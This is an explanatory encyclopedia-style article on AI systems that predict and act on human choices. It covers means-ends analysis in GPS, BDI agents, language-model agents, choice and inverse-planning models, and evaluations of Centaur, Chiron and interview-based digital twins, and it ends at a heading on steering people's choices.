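# AI systems that model human planning and choice: influence, autonomy and delegation

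## What does it mean for a machine to simulate planning and choice?

The simulation of human planning and choice is an area of artificial intelligence (AI) that covers programs that predict people's decisions and programs that make decisions for them. It draws on psychology, economics and the philosophy of action. Work on it began in the 1950s, when researchers at the RAND Corporation in California and the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh wrote programs to solve logic problems the way students do. Online shops and streaming services now use programs to predict what a customer will pick next, and newer systems can take a request in ordinary language and then search, book and pay on the customer's behalf. The spread of these programs has raised practical worries that predicting people's choices may also help others change them, and that people who let a program choose for them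 may lose some control over their own lives.

### A model of a person and a stand-in for one

The word "simulate" covers two roles. A program can model a person, using facts about her and her situation to predict what she will choose. It can also act in a person's place, deciding what to do and doing it, while she bears the consequences.

An assistant that books travel can both model a person's choices and act as her stand-in. Suppose a woman asks one to get her to a conference in another city. From her past trips, the assistant predicts that she would take a morning train over a cheaper flight, and a hotel near the venue over one with a pool. So far it is a model of her, and she could test it by making the bookings herself and comparing. It becomes her stand-in when it searches the timetables, buys a ticket, finds the hotel full and books another.

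Predicting a person's choices and choosing on her behalf have different standards of success. If a traveler always forgets luggage fees when she compares fares, an accurate model of her leaves them out too, because its job is to predict the fare she would pick. A good assistant acting for her includes them. An assistant that simply books the predicted fare repeats her mistake at her expense, but one that departs from the prediction needs some other reason to think that doing so serves her.

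Models of people come in two main forms. A choice model is a mathematical or neural model that predicts which option a person will take. A simulated person, also called a digital twin, is a language model (a neural network that produces text) told to answer or choose as a particular individual or type of person would. Today, the system that stands in for a person is usually an AI agent, which is given a goal and takes a series of actions with tools to reach it.

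### Goals, plans and utility

A goal is a state of affairs to bring about, such as being at the conference by nine on Tuesday. A sub-goal, such as having a ticket, is a goal that matters because it helps achieve another. A plan is a set of steps and sub-goals, often with gaps, that should lead from the present situation to the goal. A policy, which is more general, is a rule that gives an action for each circumstance that may come up, such as "if the meeting starts before ten, travel the evening before". In *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), the philosopher Michael Bratman came close to this idea when he described a plan, in the abstract, as "some sort of partial function from circumstances to actions".

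A preference is a ranking of one option above another. Utility puts numbers on the ranking, so that a better outcome has a higher number, and the numbers allow a program to deal with uncertainty. The expected utility of an option is the utility of each outcome it might have, multiplied by the probability of that outcome, and added up:

EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) × u(o)

Here a is the option, o runs over its possible outcomes, p is probability and u is utility. Suppose a train has a 90% chance of arriving on time, which is worth 10 to the traveller, and a 10% chance of arriving late, which is worth 2. Its expected utility is 9.2. A flight with a 70% chance of an outcome worth 12 and a 30% chance of one worth nothing has an expected utility of 8.4, so the train is the better option. A program can't observe these numbers directly and has to estimate them, usually from past choices. But a choice is imperfect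 evidence of a preference, since the traveller may have booked the first hotel on the list because she was in a hurry.

### The General Problem Solver

The General Problem Solver (GPS) dates from 1957, according to Wikipedia's *General Problem Solver*. Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw of RAND and Herbert Simon of Carnegie built it and presented it at a conference in Paris in June 1959, and the magazine Computers and Automation (1959) printed their paper the next month. Their earlier program, the Logic Theorist, had proved theorems with heuristics, rules of thumb that often help but guarantee nothing. Those heuristics came largely from the designers' introspection. For GPS, they instead asked college sophomores to solve problems in symbolic logic while "thinking aloud", and wrote the program to fit, as closely as they could, what the students said and the steps they wrote down.

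GPS therefore modeled a person and also did the person's task. By 1961 Newell and Simon were presenting it as a simulation of human thought. The 1959 paper left the question of how well GPS fitted the students to another publication. The comparison was also narrow, covering students doing logic exercises.

GPS handles any problem that a programmer can state in terms of objects and operators. An operator turns one object into another, as a saw turns logs into boards. In chess, the positions are objects, the legal moves are operators, and the problem is to get from the current position to one where the opponent is in checkmate. GPS uses means-ends analysis, in which it compares the current object with the goal, finds a difference, and looks for an operator that reduces it. Newell, Shaw and Simon explained the method with the example of a parent who wants to take his son to nursery school.

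| Goal | Difference | Operator | Obstacle, which sets the next sub-goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the boy to nursery school | Distance | The car | The car won't work |
| Make the car work | It needs a new battery | A repair shop, which has batteries | The shop doesn't know he needs one |
| Let the shop know | Communication | The telephone | None so far |

The example stops at the telephone, but working back up the table gives the remaining steps. The call removes the last obstacle, the shop fits the battery, the car runs, and the parent can do what he set out to do.

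GPS carries out this reasoning with three types of goal. To transform one object into another, it compares them and sets the goal of reducing the difference. To reduce a difference, it looks up an operator that affects differences of that kind and sets the goal of applying it. To apply an operator, it checks whether the object meets the operator's input conditions, and if not, it sets the goal of transforming the object until it does. This last goal is of the first type, so the procedure can call itself repeatedly, creating sub-goals within sub-goals. Before working on any goal, GPS estimates whether it is worth achieving and likely to succeed. It also ranks differences by difficulty and works on the hard ones first, even if doing so creates new, easier ones. In the parent's case, the problem of distance is replaced by the easier problem of a flat battery, which is in turn replaced by the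 need to make a phone call.

For longer problems, a planning method removes detail (in logic, the signs, connectives and order of terms), solves the simpler problem that remains, and uses that solution as an outline for solving the full problem.

Newell, Shaw and Simon called breaking goals into easier ones a heuristic principle, without claiming that it always works, and noted that no chess or checkers program of the day made essential use of it. The program also needed a good deal of human preparation. For logic, they supplied the operators, the ranking of differences and the table linking each difference to the operators that affect it, although they thought a program could work out the links itself. People had to supply the goal too. Means-ends analysis starts after somebody has decided that the boy should go to nursery school, and it cannot help with that decision. Joseph Weizenbaum,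 a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, later made the choice of goals central to his case against handing human judgement to computers.

### What an intention adds to a desire

Unlike a theorem, a train timetable may change while a program is reasoning about it. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) identified two research traditions that neglected this difference. AI planners computed a sequence of steps for future conditions that they assumed would not change. Decision theorists took a list of options as given and picked the one with the highest expected utility. Any real agent, human or robot, needs time for such calculations, and the longer they take, the more likely it is that the world has changed in ways that invalidate their assumptions. The paper's proposed remedy came from Bratman's philosophy of intention.

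A person can rationally want to do two things while knowing that she can't do both. Bratman's example in 1984 was wanting to play basketball and finish his paper on the same day. It would be irrational to intend both, because intentions coordinate what a person does over time and therefore have to fit into a plan that could succeed if her beliefs are true.

Trying has looser requirements than intending. Bratman imagines playing two video games at once, one with each hand. Each has a target that is hard to hit, and the machines shut down if both targets are about to be hit. Aiming at both makes sense because it raises the chance of hitting one, but intending to hit both would not. If he hits one, he has hit it intentionally, and Bratman concludes that a person can do something intentionally without having intended to do exactly that.

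Bratman's book (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans. Settling on a plan changes how a person reasons. In an example from Bratman and colleagues, a person who plans to attend a meeting works out how to get there on time, ignores options that would keep her away, and arranges other things on the assumption that she will be there. A desire to attend would not by itself commit her to any of this. A plan can also have gaps. She may intend to buy a book but decide later how to get to the shop and which credit card to use, as long as she decides in time. Filling a gap can create new conflicts. Spending all her cash at lunch is compatible with a plan to buy the book, but not once she decides to pay for it in cash.

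Some philosophers deny that intentions are a separate kind of mental state. In *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, Sinhababu defends the view that an intention is a desire paired with a belief, against Bratman's argument that such pairs cannot explain how intentions control conduct, persist and feed into further reasoning. Engineers can largely ignore this dispute because, as Cariani observes in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, a designer has good reason to represent intentions separately in a program if they function differently from desires there, whatever intentions consist of in people.

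It is harder for the engineer to decide when the agent should reopen a settled plan. The 1988 design has a filter that screens out options incompatible with existing plans, and an override that lets some of them through for deliberation. Cariani illustrates it with a trip to New York for a Broadway musical. The traveller has paid for the train tickets and hotel when a favourite artist announces a show in the Washington area. By default, the filter excludes the concert. If the override lets it through, the traveller compares the two and may still go to New York; if she changes her mind, she has to cancel reservations and sell tickets. The override has to be selective, because responding to everything would make planning pointless and responding to nothing would leave the agent stuck with a bad plan. It also has to use much less computation than full deliberation, so it will sometimes make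 mistakes. Cariani proposes reopening the question when an incompatible option is valuable enough on some single dimension that takes almost no effort to assess.

Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff, at the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute, turned the belief-desire-intention (BDI) design into working software. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) describes OASIS, an air-traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport with live radar data. The psychological words name parts of the program. Beliefs are its current information, which may be wrong, about things such as wind. Desires are its objectives, such as landing one aircraft at 19:00 and the next at 19:01, and they may conflict. Intentions are the courses of action it has selected. On each pass through its main loop, the program reads new events, generates options from a library of ready-made plans, adds the selected ones to its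 intentions, takes the next action, and drops whatever has succeeded or become impossible. Each plan has a triggering event, a precondition, and a body of actions and sub-goals.

The sequencing part of OASIS kept to its landing sequence until all the aircraft were down or the next one could no longer make its assigned time. Strict decision theory would have had it recalculate the whole sequence at every change in the wind, while a conventional program would have run to the end regardless. Rao and Georgeff called OASIS's approach single-minded commitment. They contrasted it with a blindly committed agent, which rejects any information that conflicts with its plan, and an open-minded one, which also drops a plan when its desires change. Since the trials were still running, their paper is better evidence that the design could cope with a live airport, with up to seventy or eighty agents running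 at once, than that it landed aircraft better than controllers did.

### How a language-model agent works

Present-day AI agents are built around a language model, which ordinary software calls in a loop. The software sends the model the user's request, standing instructions, a list of tools (such as a web search, a timetable query or a payment form) and a record of the work so far. The model returns text, often reasoning about the next step followed by a tool call in a fixed format. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the record and sends everything back to the model. The loop continues until the model produces a final answer, the software reaches a limit on steps or spending, or it pauses to ask for the user's approval.

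For the conference trip, the agent's first output might be a list of sub-goals in plain words: find the venue, find trains that arrive by nine, find a hotel nearby, check the total against the budget, and pay. If the hotel's site returns "no rooms", that result goes into the record, and the agent's next output may revise the plan, without any separate planning program, by picking another hotel or moving the journey to an earlier day.

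Seven Mental's *手段-目的分析(Means-Ends Analysis)*, a developer's online notebook, maps this loop onto means-ends analysis. The reasoning text corresponds to finding the difference, the tool call to applying an operator, and the tool's required inputs to the operator's preconditions. This is one programmer's analogy, and it describes the sequence of steps better than the mechanism that chooses them. A person could open the table in GPS and see why the program had picked an operator, but a language-model agent chooses sub-goals using a trained network that has no such table. The agent also doesn't need a separate store of intentions. Its plan may exist only as text in the record, so unless the surrounding software adds checks, a constraint from the first step ("no flights") is not guaranteed to still govern the twentieth.

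Requests also leave out some preferences. The traveller did not mention aisle seats or say how much she values an extra half-hour of sleep. The agent has to guess what she would want, so an agent that acts for a person usually contains a model of that person, even if nobody built one on purpose.

### Influence, delegation and autonomy

An assistant like this can affect its user in several ways. Persuasion is changing someone's beliefs or choices through communication, fairly or unfairly. For example, the assistant might tell the user, truthfully or not, that the train is more punctual. Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing a person's reasoning or exploiting its weaknesses, though philosophers dispute the exact definition. A fake countdown clock beside the fare would be manipulation. A nudge, such as listing the train first, changes how options are presented in a way that alters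 choices without removing any option or changing its cost much. Choice engineering uses a quantitative choice model to compute the conditions that will push people towards a target option. If the user wants different things after months with the assistant, and the assistant caused the change, she has undergone a preference shift.

Delegation means giving a system a task together with the authority to make the choices the task requires. A traveler delegates when she asks an assistant to choose and book a train, but not when she only asks it to list the trains. Deference means adopting a system's suggestion on a matter one could have judged oneself. Agenda control is the power to influence an outcome by deciding which options are considered and in what order. An assistant that shows the traveler three hotels out of two hundred has a great deal of agenda control, even if she makes the final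 choice.

Autonomy is a person's ability to decide and act on her own values. Engineers use the same word for machines that run without a human operator. In *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the 'autonomy' of AI*, Prunkl argues that more of one need not mean less of the other, although the shared word suggests that it does. Human autonomy on this account requires authenticity, which means that a person's beliefs and values are really hers and not the product of manipulation, and agency, which means that she can act on them and has meaningful options. A machine's "autonomy" is only the degree to which it acts without human direction, and it is valuable only as far as it helps with the task.

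Prunkl tests the supposed trade-off between machine independence and human autonomy on a case without machines. Sarah is unusually busy, so she asks her friend John to do her grocery shopping and choose what he wants. She has hardly given up her autonomy, since nobody forced her to ask him or to eat what he bought. The case is less clear if she had no time to shop and therefore no real alternative. Prunkl replies that people already depend on electricity and on one another, so dependence alone cannot destroy autonomy, and what matters is whether the dependence is legitimate and morally defensible. This leaves open what makes dependence legitimate, but it does show that a person need not lose autonomy when a machine acts independently. A traveller who knowingly leaves a whole trip to an agent may keep her autonomy, while a hotel search page that books nothing can still mislead her into a choice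 she would reject on reflection.

Prunkl accepts that systems with much operational independence can do harm. An automated loan decision can close off options that shape an applicant's life, and a recommendation algorithm can keep people on a platform longer than they would approve of if they thought about it. Sarah's case helps little with the loan, because she delegated a choice about her own groceries, whereas the bank delegates a decision whose result the applicant bears. A rule that humans must be free to decide what they delegate to machines is therefore incomplete, as Prunkl notes of one such proposal, until it specifies whether "humans" means users, operators, or citizens at large.

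## How do machines infer people's goals and predict their choices, and how well?

An assistant that books trains for someone needs a rule linking what she values to what she will probably do. Expected utility alone is a poor rule because it implies that she always takes the best option, whereas people misread prices, try things out of curiosity and change their minds. Most choice models therefore give every option a probability, with higher probabilities for better options.

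### From values to choices

A common rule of this kind is softmax:

P(a) = exp(β × Q(a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(b))

Here P(a) is the probability that the person chooses option a, Q(a) is the value she places on it, and exp is the exponential function. The sum runs over all the options b, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The number β, which modellers call the inverse temperature, sets how closely her choices follow her values. If β is 0, she picks at random. As β grows, the probability that she takes the option she values most rises towards 1. With two options, the probabilities depend only on β and the difference in value. If a train is worth 1 more to her than a flight, she takes the train with a probability of 88% when β is 2, and 62% when β is 0.5.

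People also have to learn what their options are worth. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, explain the standard model with two slot machines, one of which pays out on 20% of plays and the other on 80%. The player starts out not knowing which is which. After each play, the model updates the value of the machine she used:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

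Here r is the reward she has received (1 for a payout, 0 for nothing), and the Q on the right is the value she gave the machine beforehand. Their difference, r − Q, is the prediction error. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that error added to the value. With α = 0.3 and a starting value of 0, a first payout raises the value to 0.3, a second raises it to 0.51, and a loss on the third play lowers it to about 0.36. Psychologists call this formula the Rescorla-Wagner rule. In AI it is the simplest case of Q-learning, whose general form also counts rewards that an action makes available later.

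A program fits the model to a particular person by finding the α and β that make her recorded choices most probable. These two numbers describe how fast she learns and how consistently she acts on what she has learned. A third parameter may be necessary because people tend to repeat themselves. Wilson and Collins track how often the player has recently chosen each machine, whether or not it paid, and raise the odds of her choosing it again accordingly. Somebody who buys the same coffee every morning may love it or may do so out of habit, and a modeller can tell the difference only if the data include some mornings when the coffee was bad.

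### From choices back to goals

Softmax gives the probability of an act when the person's values are known. An observer usually has the opposite problem, since he sees the act and wants to know the values. Inverse planning solves it with Bayes' rule, which multiplies how plausible each goal was beforehand by how probable the act would be under that goal:

P(goal | act) ∝ P(act | goal) × P(goal)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing each result by the total over all the goals turns them into probabilities.

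Suppose a shopper chooses between two versions of an item and buys the more expensive one. That version gives her 1 unit more utility than the cheaper one if she values quality, and 1 unit less if she values price. With β = 2, softmax gives a quality-minded shopper an 88% chance of making this purchase and a price-minded shopper a 12% chance. An observer who initially gave each possibility a probability of 0.5 should now assign a probability of 0.88 to her valuing quality. If she buys the more expensive item again, the same calculation, starting from 0.88, gives 0.98. If she then buys the cheaper item once, the probability returns to 0.88. The calculation treats each purchase as independent evidence, so the observer would become too confident if she made the second purchase out of habit.

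*Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) tested whether people reason in a similar way. Participants watched an animated figure move through a simple scene with several possible destinations and rated how likely each was to be its goal. A model that applied Bayes' rule, assuming the figure took roughly efficient routes, produced similar ratings. This is evidence about how people infer goals, but it doesn't show that either the people or the model inferred them correctly, since an animated figure has no goals of its own.

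Engineers call the same problem inverse reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation, and looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, started from the behaviour and looked for a reward function that would make it optimal. Too many functions qualify, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all behaviour equally good and therefore optimal. They therefore preferred reward functions that make the observed behaviour better than the alternatives by a wide margin. Ziebart and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the assumption that people act optimally. They applied a softmax rule to whole routes, so that a route's probability grows exponentially with its total reward. They used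 this model to infer what taxi drivers in Pittsburgh cared about when choosing roads.

Allowing for mistakes creates another problem, because β and the utilities enter the shopper's formula only as a product. A lead of 1 with β = 2 therefore predicts the same purchases as a lead of 2 with β = 1. So does a lead of −1 with β = −2, which describes a shopper who prefers the cheaper item but reliably picks the one she likes less. Watching her for longer wouldn't rule out this implausible description, because it predicts the same purchases as the other two.

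Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that the difficulty is general. They split behaviour into a reward function and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward into actions. The same behaviour fits a perfectly rational planner rewarded for doing exactly what the person does, a perfectly irrational planner with the opposite reward, and a planner that produces the actions by rote with no reward. Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when theories fit equally well, doesn't solve the problem, because these combinations are about as simple as any and may well be simpler than the true account of a person's wishes and biases.

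To infer people's goals from their choices, an observer has to assume something about their errors that the choices alone cannot establish. The observer might assume that people seldom act directly against their wishes, or that what they say after thinking it over is good evidence of what they want. People reasonably make such assumptions about one another all the time, but a program has to be given them or learn them. Suppose a traveller leaves out luggage fees when she compares fares. She may not mind the fees, or she may forget them. Both explanations predict her next booking on the same website equally well. But they lead to different predictions if the website starts to show fees up front, and to different purchases if an assistant has to decide which fare to buy for her.

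### Learning from millions of choices

A program that only has to predict choices can learn patterns from records of past choices, without inferring goals. Lin, Bouneffouf and Cecchi (2022), in *Predicting human decision making in psychological tasks with recurrent neural networks*, did this for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or betray each other. They collected 8,257 sequences of play from published experiments and trained a tiny recurrent network, a type of neural network that carries a memory from one step to the next. It reproduced the overall cooperation rate almost perfectly and had the lowest average error on individual sequences, at 0.12.

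Of the two older methods in the comparison, logistic regression came closer to the overall rate of cooperation, but its error on individual sequences was 0.75, against 0.18 for autoregression. This can happen because errors about individuals may cancel out in an average. If five players out of ten cooperate and a model predicts that the other five will, it gets the rate right but every player wrong. A model can also predict both rates and individuals well and still fail in a new situation, where the options, instructions or stakes differ from those in its training data. Accuracy about groups, individuals and new situations therefore needs separate tests.

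Neural networks usually predict choices better than formulas like Q-learning, but they are harder to interpret. Ger, Nachmani and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing the flexibility of neural networks to predict dynamic theoretical parameters*, tried to combine accuracy with interpretability. They simulated 2,000 players with known learning rates and inverse temperatures, and trained a network to recover these parameters from the players' choices. They then applied it to 101 people, of whom 33 had bipolar disorder and 34 had depression. The network predicted their choices better than a Q-learning model with fixed parameters, mainly because it did better on the two patient groups, whose parameters seemed to shift during the task. A network trained directly on human choices predicted better still, but it did not estimate learning rates or inverse temperatures.

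Centaur applies the direct approach to a large part of experimental psychology. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built it from Llama 3.1 70B, an openly released language model from Meta, and their own data set, Psych-101. The data set covers 160 experiments with 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices, all written in plain English. A typical transcript gives the instructions ("your task is to learn which type of tree grows best in each garden"), then records one participant's whole session trial by trial. The researchers left Llama's own parameters unchanged and trained a small set of added ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. Training counted only errors in predicting the human choices.

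For the main test, Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants. They scored each model by its negative log-likelihood: take the probability that the model gave to the choice the person really made, take the logarithm, reverse the sign and average over all choices. Lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, plain Llama 0.58, and a set of 14 specialised psychological and statistical models 0.56. In terms of the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that each gave to the actual choice, these scores correspond to about 64%, 56% and 57%. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where the two could be compared. The comparison was somewhat in its favour, however. Each specialised model had a single set of parameters for everybody, so it could not adjust its learning rate to a particular player, whereas Centaur could pick up a participant's habits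 from the earlier part of her session. (The paper's figure of 64% accuracy is a different number, from a single test with economic games.)

Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in Psych-101. One, from an earlier study, used a task that is in Psych-101 but replaced its story about spaceships looking for treasure with one about magic carpets. Centaur scored 0.51 and the specialised model 0.61. In a gambling game with three options, where the closest version in the training data had two, Centaur scored 0.42 and the specialised model 0.98. Logical reasoning was entirely new to Centaur, and it gave people's actual answers a typical probability of only about 19%, compared with 15% for plain Llama. In another test, Centaur played a two-option gambling game from start to finish, with only its own choices as history. On average, it won about as much as people did (54.1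 points, compared with 52.8), and it explored the option it knew less about to a similar extent.

Critics soon questioned what Centaur had learned. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, removed crucial information from the instructions and found that Centaur still predicted choices much better than the specialised models. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, made more drastic changes to the four tasks on which Centaur did best. Centaur beat the specialised models on all four tasks with the instructions deleted, and on all four with the instructions replaced by an order to output the letter J every time. Given only the sequence of choices, it still beat the specialised models on two.

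Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on statistical cues, such as a participant's tendency to repeat or alternate her answers, and does not understand the tasks. Their results support the first claim better than the second. Centaur did significantly better with the true instructions than in any of the altered conditions, so it made some use of the instructions. Deleting them also leaves a good deal of information, because the record of each trial still describes the tree, the response and the points. The condition that told Centaur to output J is stronger evidence for the second claim. A person who received that instruction would press J, but Centaur kept predicting the choices of people who had received a different one. This failure in a new situation matters to anyone who wants to use such a model to find out how people would respond to a change in the rules. Liu and Ding say that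 the general approach may still be sound and that researchers should test it on more unusual cases.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) accepts that Centaur may predict well but disputes that it is a model of cognition. Centaur doesn't explain how people reach their choices, and a network of this kind would probably fit any sufficiently regular data, human or otherwise. In an apparent counterexample from the original paper, Centaur predicted people's moves in economic games with 64% accuracy but an artificial player's with only 35%. However, it was trained on human choices and not on that player's, so the result doesn't show what it would have learned from other data.

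In one case, Binz and colleagues used Centaur to help explain how people choose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. A reasoning language model, DeepSeek-R1, suggested that people count the positive ratings and turn to the best expert only to break a tie. Using Centaur as a benchmark for how much of the behaviour was predictable, the researchers looked for choices that it predicted well and this rule did not. They found people choosing a product with fewer positive ratings because a better expert had approved it. The researchers then revised the rule to weigh the number of ratings against the quality of the experts. The revised rule fitted the data as well as Centaur did, and a person can read it.

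### From choices to personal records

Chiron, a model from November 2026, starts from records of the person, whereas Psych-101 contains little about its participants besides their choices. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, trained and tested Chiron on 288,307 records, some of them synthetic, with about 1.4 million answers and decisions. A language model turns someone's questionnaire answers, essays or social media posts into a long list of numbers. A second component scores the person on 109 traits and attitudes, such as conscientiousness, by comparing this list with a learned pattern for each. The language model then uses the same information to predict answers the researchers had withheld.

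In one demonstration, Ye and colleagues took a short description of a person's habits and replaced three disorganised habits with organised ones, one at a time. Chiron's score for the person's conscientiousness rose from −0.33 to 0.89. Its prediction of how much the person would enjoy maintaining employee records, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose in steps from 2.26 to 4.35. The prediction from the language model they built Chiron from stayed near 1 until the last change, then jumped to 4.96.

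Across 29 areas of behaviour, Chiron correctly predicted an average of 50.4% of the withheld answers. Three leading language models given the same records scored between 39.3% and 41.8%. In four areas that Ye and colleagues had kept out of its prediction training, Chiron's accuracy fell to 39.1%, compared with 31.2% to 37.0% for the other models. These areas were not entirely new, since all four are questionnaires and three also appear in the data for Chiron's trait measurements. It is hard to say how good 50.4% is, because Ye and colleagues mainly compare Chiron with other language models rather than with guessing the most common answer or with people's own consistency.

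### Simulated persons

The simplest way to build a digital twin of someone is to put information about them in a model's prompt, without any special training. In 2024, Joon Sung Park of Stanford University and his colleagues reported doing this for about a thousand Americans, using transcripts of two-hour interviews. The simulations predicted participants' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

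*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), the current version of the work, uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and adds comparisons. An AI interviewer asked 1,052 adults about their life stories and views on society. The participants also filled in surveys, took a personality test and played five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. The error for the games is the average distance between the predicted and real choices on a scale from 0 to 1, so lower is better.

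| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers correct | Personality (correlation) | Economic games (error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group's commonest answer or average | 59.3% | – | 0.28 |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.95 | 0.21 |

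The comparison with people's own consistency is fair, since no simulation should be expected to match answers that people would themselves change. But it makes weak methods look better than they are, because guessing the most common answer for everybody already achieves 75% of people's own consistency on the survey. A better measure is how far a simulation closes the gap between the accuracy of that guess and people's consistency when retested. By this measure, simulations based on the interview close half of the gap, those based on the interview and survey answers together close two thirds, and those based on demographic facts close almost none.

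Some of the gain comes from finding answers stated in the interviews. According to Park and colleagues, the interviews contain explicit answers to about 10% of the survey questions and grounds for inferring the answers to about another 40%. For instance, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Much of an interview also seems redundant, since accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when the researchers removed a random 80% of each transcript.

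The extra information did not help in the economic games, the part of the study closest to real choice. Every simulation, with or without it, had about the same error as guessing the group average for everyone. The simulations with survey answers were somewhat worse than those with only demographic facts at telling who would give more and who would give less. They favored the choices that earn the most money too heavily. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. If so, an assistant that has had a long conversation with a customer may still predict her spending less well than her opinions.

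Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested simulated answers more stringently. They used Twin-2K-500, a public data set of about 2,000 Americans who each answered more than 500 questions. An earlier study had built a digital twin of each person from these answers and reported an accuracy of 88% relative to how consistently the people themselves answered. Peng and colleagues invited the same people to 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods, and gave the twins the same questions. They measured accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's. For example, a twin scores 0.83 if it answers 6 when the person answers 5 on a seven-point scale.

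Across all outcomes, the twins scored 0.748. Random answers scored 0.629, a language model with no information about the person scored 0.734, and one with only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746. The hundreds of personal answers therefore added almost nothing by this measure, though they helped somewhat in telling people apart. For each outcome, Peng and colleagues calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, which shows whether people who give higher answers have twins that do too. The correlation averaged 0.20 for full twins and 0.15 for twins with only demographic facts.

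Twins can do better on one measure without doing better on the other, as an example from Peng and colleagues shows. Two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4. Twins with only demographic facts might answer 3 for both, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. The average error is 1 point in both cases, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order. That may be enough for a company deciding whom to contact first, but not for an assistant that has to know what one particular person would accept.

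The twins' predictions were still weak with better language models. Most of the results come from GPT-4.1, but Peng and colleagues also tried others, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the best average correlation was 0.23. Twins that used Centaur did worse than those that used GPT. The twins' answers also varied less than real people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.

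Park and colleagues later repeated some of these checks on their own data, with more encouraging results. Simulations from demographic facts agreed more often with a generic simulation not based on any particular person (75% of the time) than with the person they were supposed to represent (61%). Simulations from interview and survey answers agreed more often with the person (73%) than with the generic simulation (64%). Accuracy also varied by education and income no more than people's own consistency did. The newer language model, the interviews and the choice of questions may all have contributed to the better results. The General Social Survey questions are about work, family, religion and politics, which the interviews also covered. Peng and colleagues asked about particular news articles, job offers and online services, and a person's life story is less useful for predicting those answers.

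### Groups and new situations

Predictions of what a population thinks can be useful even if the model makes many mistakes about individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tests a model that can run on a laptop and was trained without interviews or individual records. Its error is the share of answers that would have to move to another option for the predicted distribution to match the real one. On questions left out of its training, from surveys it had otherwise seen, the error was about 4.5%, compared with 5.1% for a conventional statistical model and 5.6% for using the national result for every group. The improvement over using the national result is real but small. The model was more useful for predicting which way groups would differ. It got the direction right 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for the statistical model.

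Peng and colleagues' twins did less well at predicting average answers. On a typical outcome, the twins' average was about a third of a standard deviation from the people's. Peng and colleagues calculated that a researcher could expect about the same error from asking ten real people. A market researcher with a budget for a few dozen interviews might therefore learn more from them than from the twins. Companies already sell simulated respondents, however, and investors have put $100 million into one start-up that builds on Park's work.

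Simulated groups also tend to exaggerate the results of experiments. Researchers often report an effect as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If a message raises people's average rating by half a point and the standard deviation is 1.5, the effect is 0.33. If simulated people show the same half-point rise but vary less, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the effect is 1. In the five experiments that Park and colleagues repeated, simulations based on demographic facts overestimated effects by a median factor of about 8, and those that used interviews and surveys by a factor of about 5. The simulations were much better at ranking the effects by size, with a correlation of 0.92 for the richer simulations, though five experiments are too few to rely on.

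Ye and colleagues tried to train this fault out of Chiron. For 63 published experiments, they collected answers from various language models and edited as few of them as possible until the averages, the spread and the effects matched those of the real participants. They then trained Chiron to produce answers with the same spread. On 15 other experiments, its average error in Cohen's d was 0.22, compared with 0.80 for the language model it came from and between 1.25 and 3.90 for the three leading models. Ye and colleagues attribute the leading models' larger errors to training that rewards helpful and conventional answers, which makes simulated people too alike. Chiron correctly found no significant effect in 14 comparisons, against 2 to 5 for the other models, but it detected only 20 of the real effects, while they detected 29 to 31.

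Predictions about new situations remain the hardest to assess, because a language model's training data may already describe the experiment used to test it. For example, Peng and colleagues tested twins for the default effect, people's tendency to stay with whatever option is already selected. The twins showed a strong effect in a well-known published experiment but none in a new one that the researchers had designed. They also failed to reproduce two well-known shopping effects in which adding a third product changes how people choose between the first two. A company that used such twins to test a new default setting could wrongly conclude that it would not affect customers' choices.

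## Can a model of people's choices be used to steer them?

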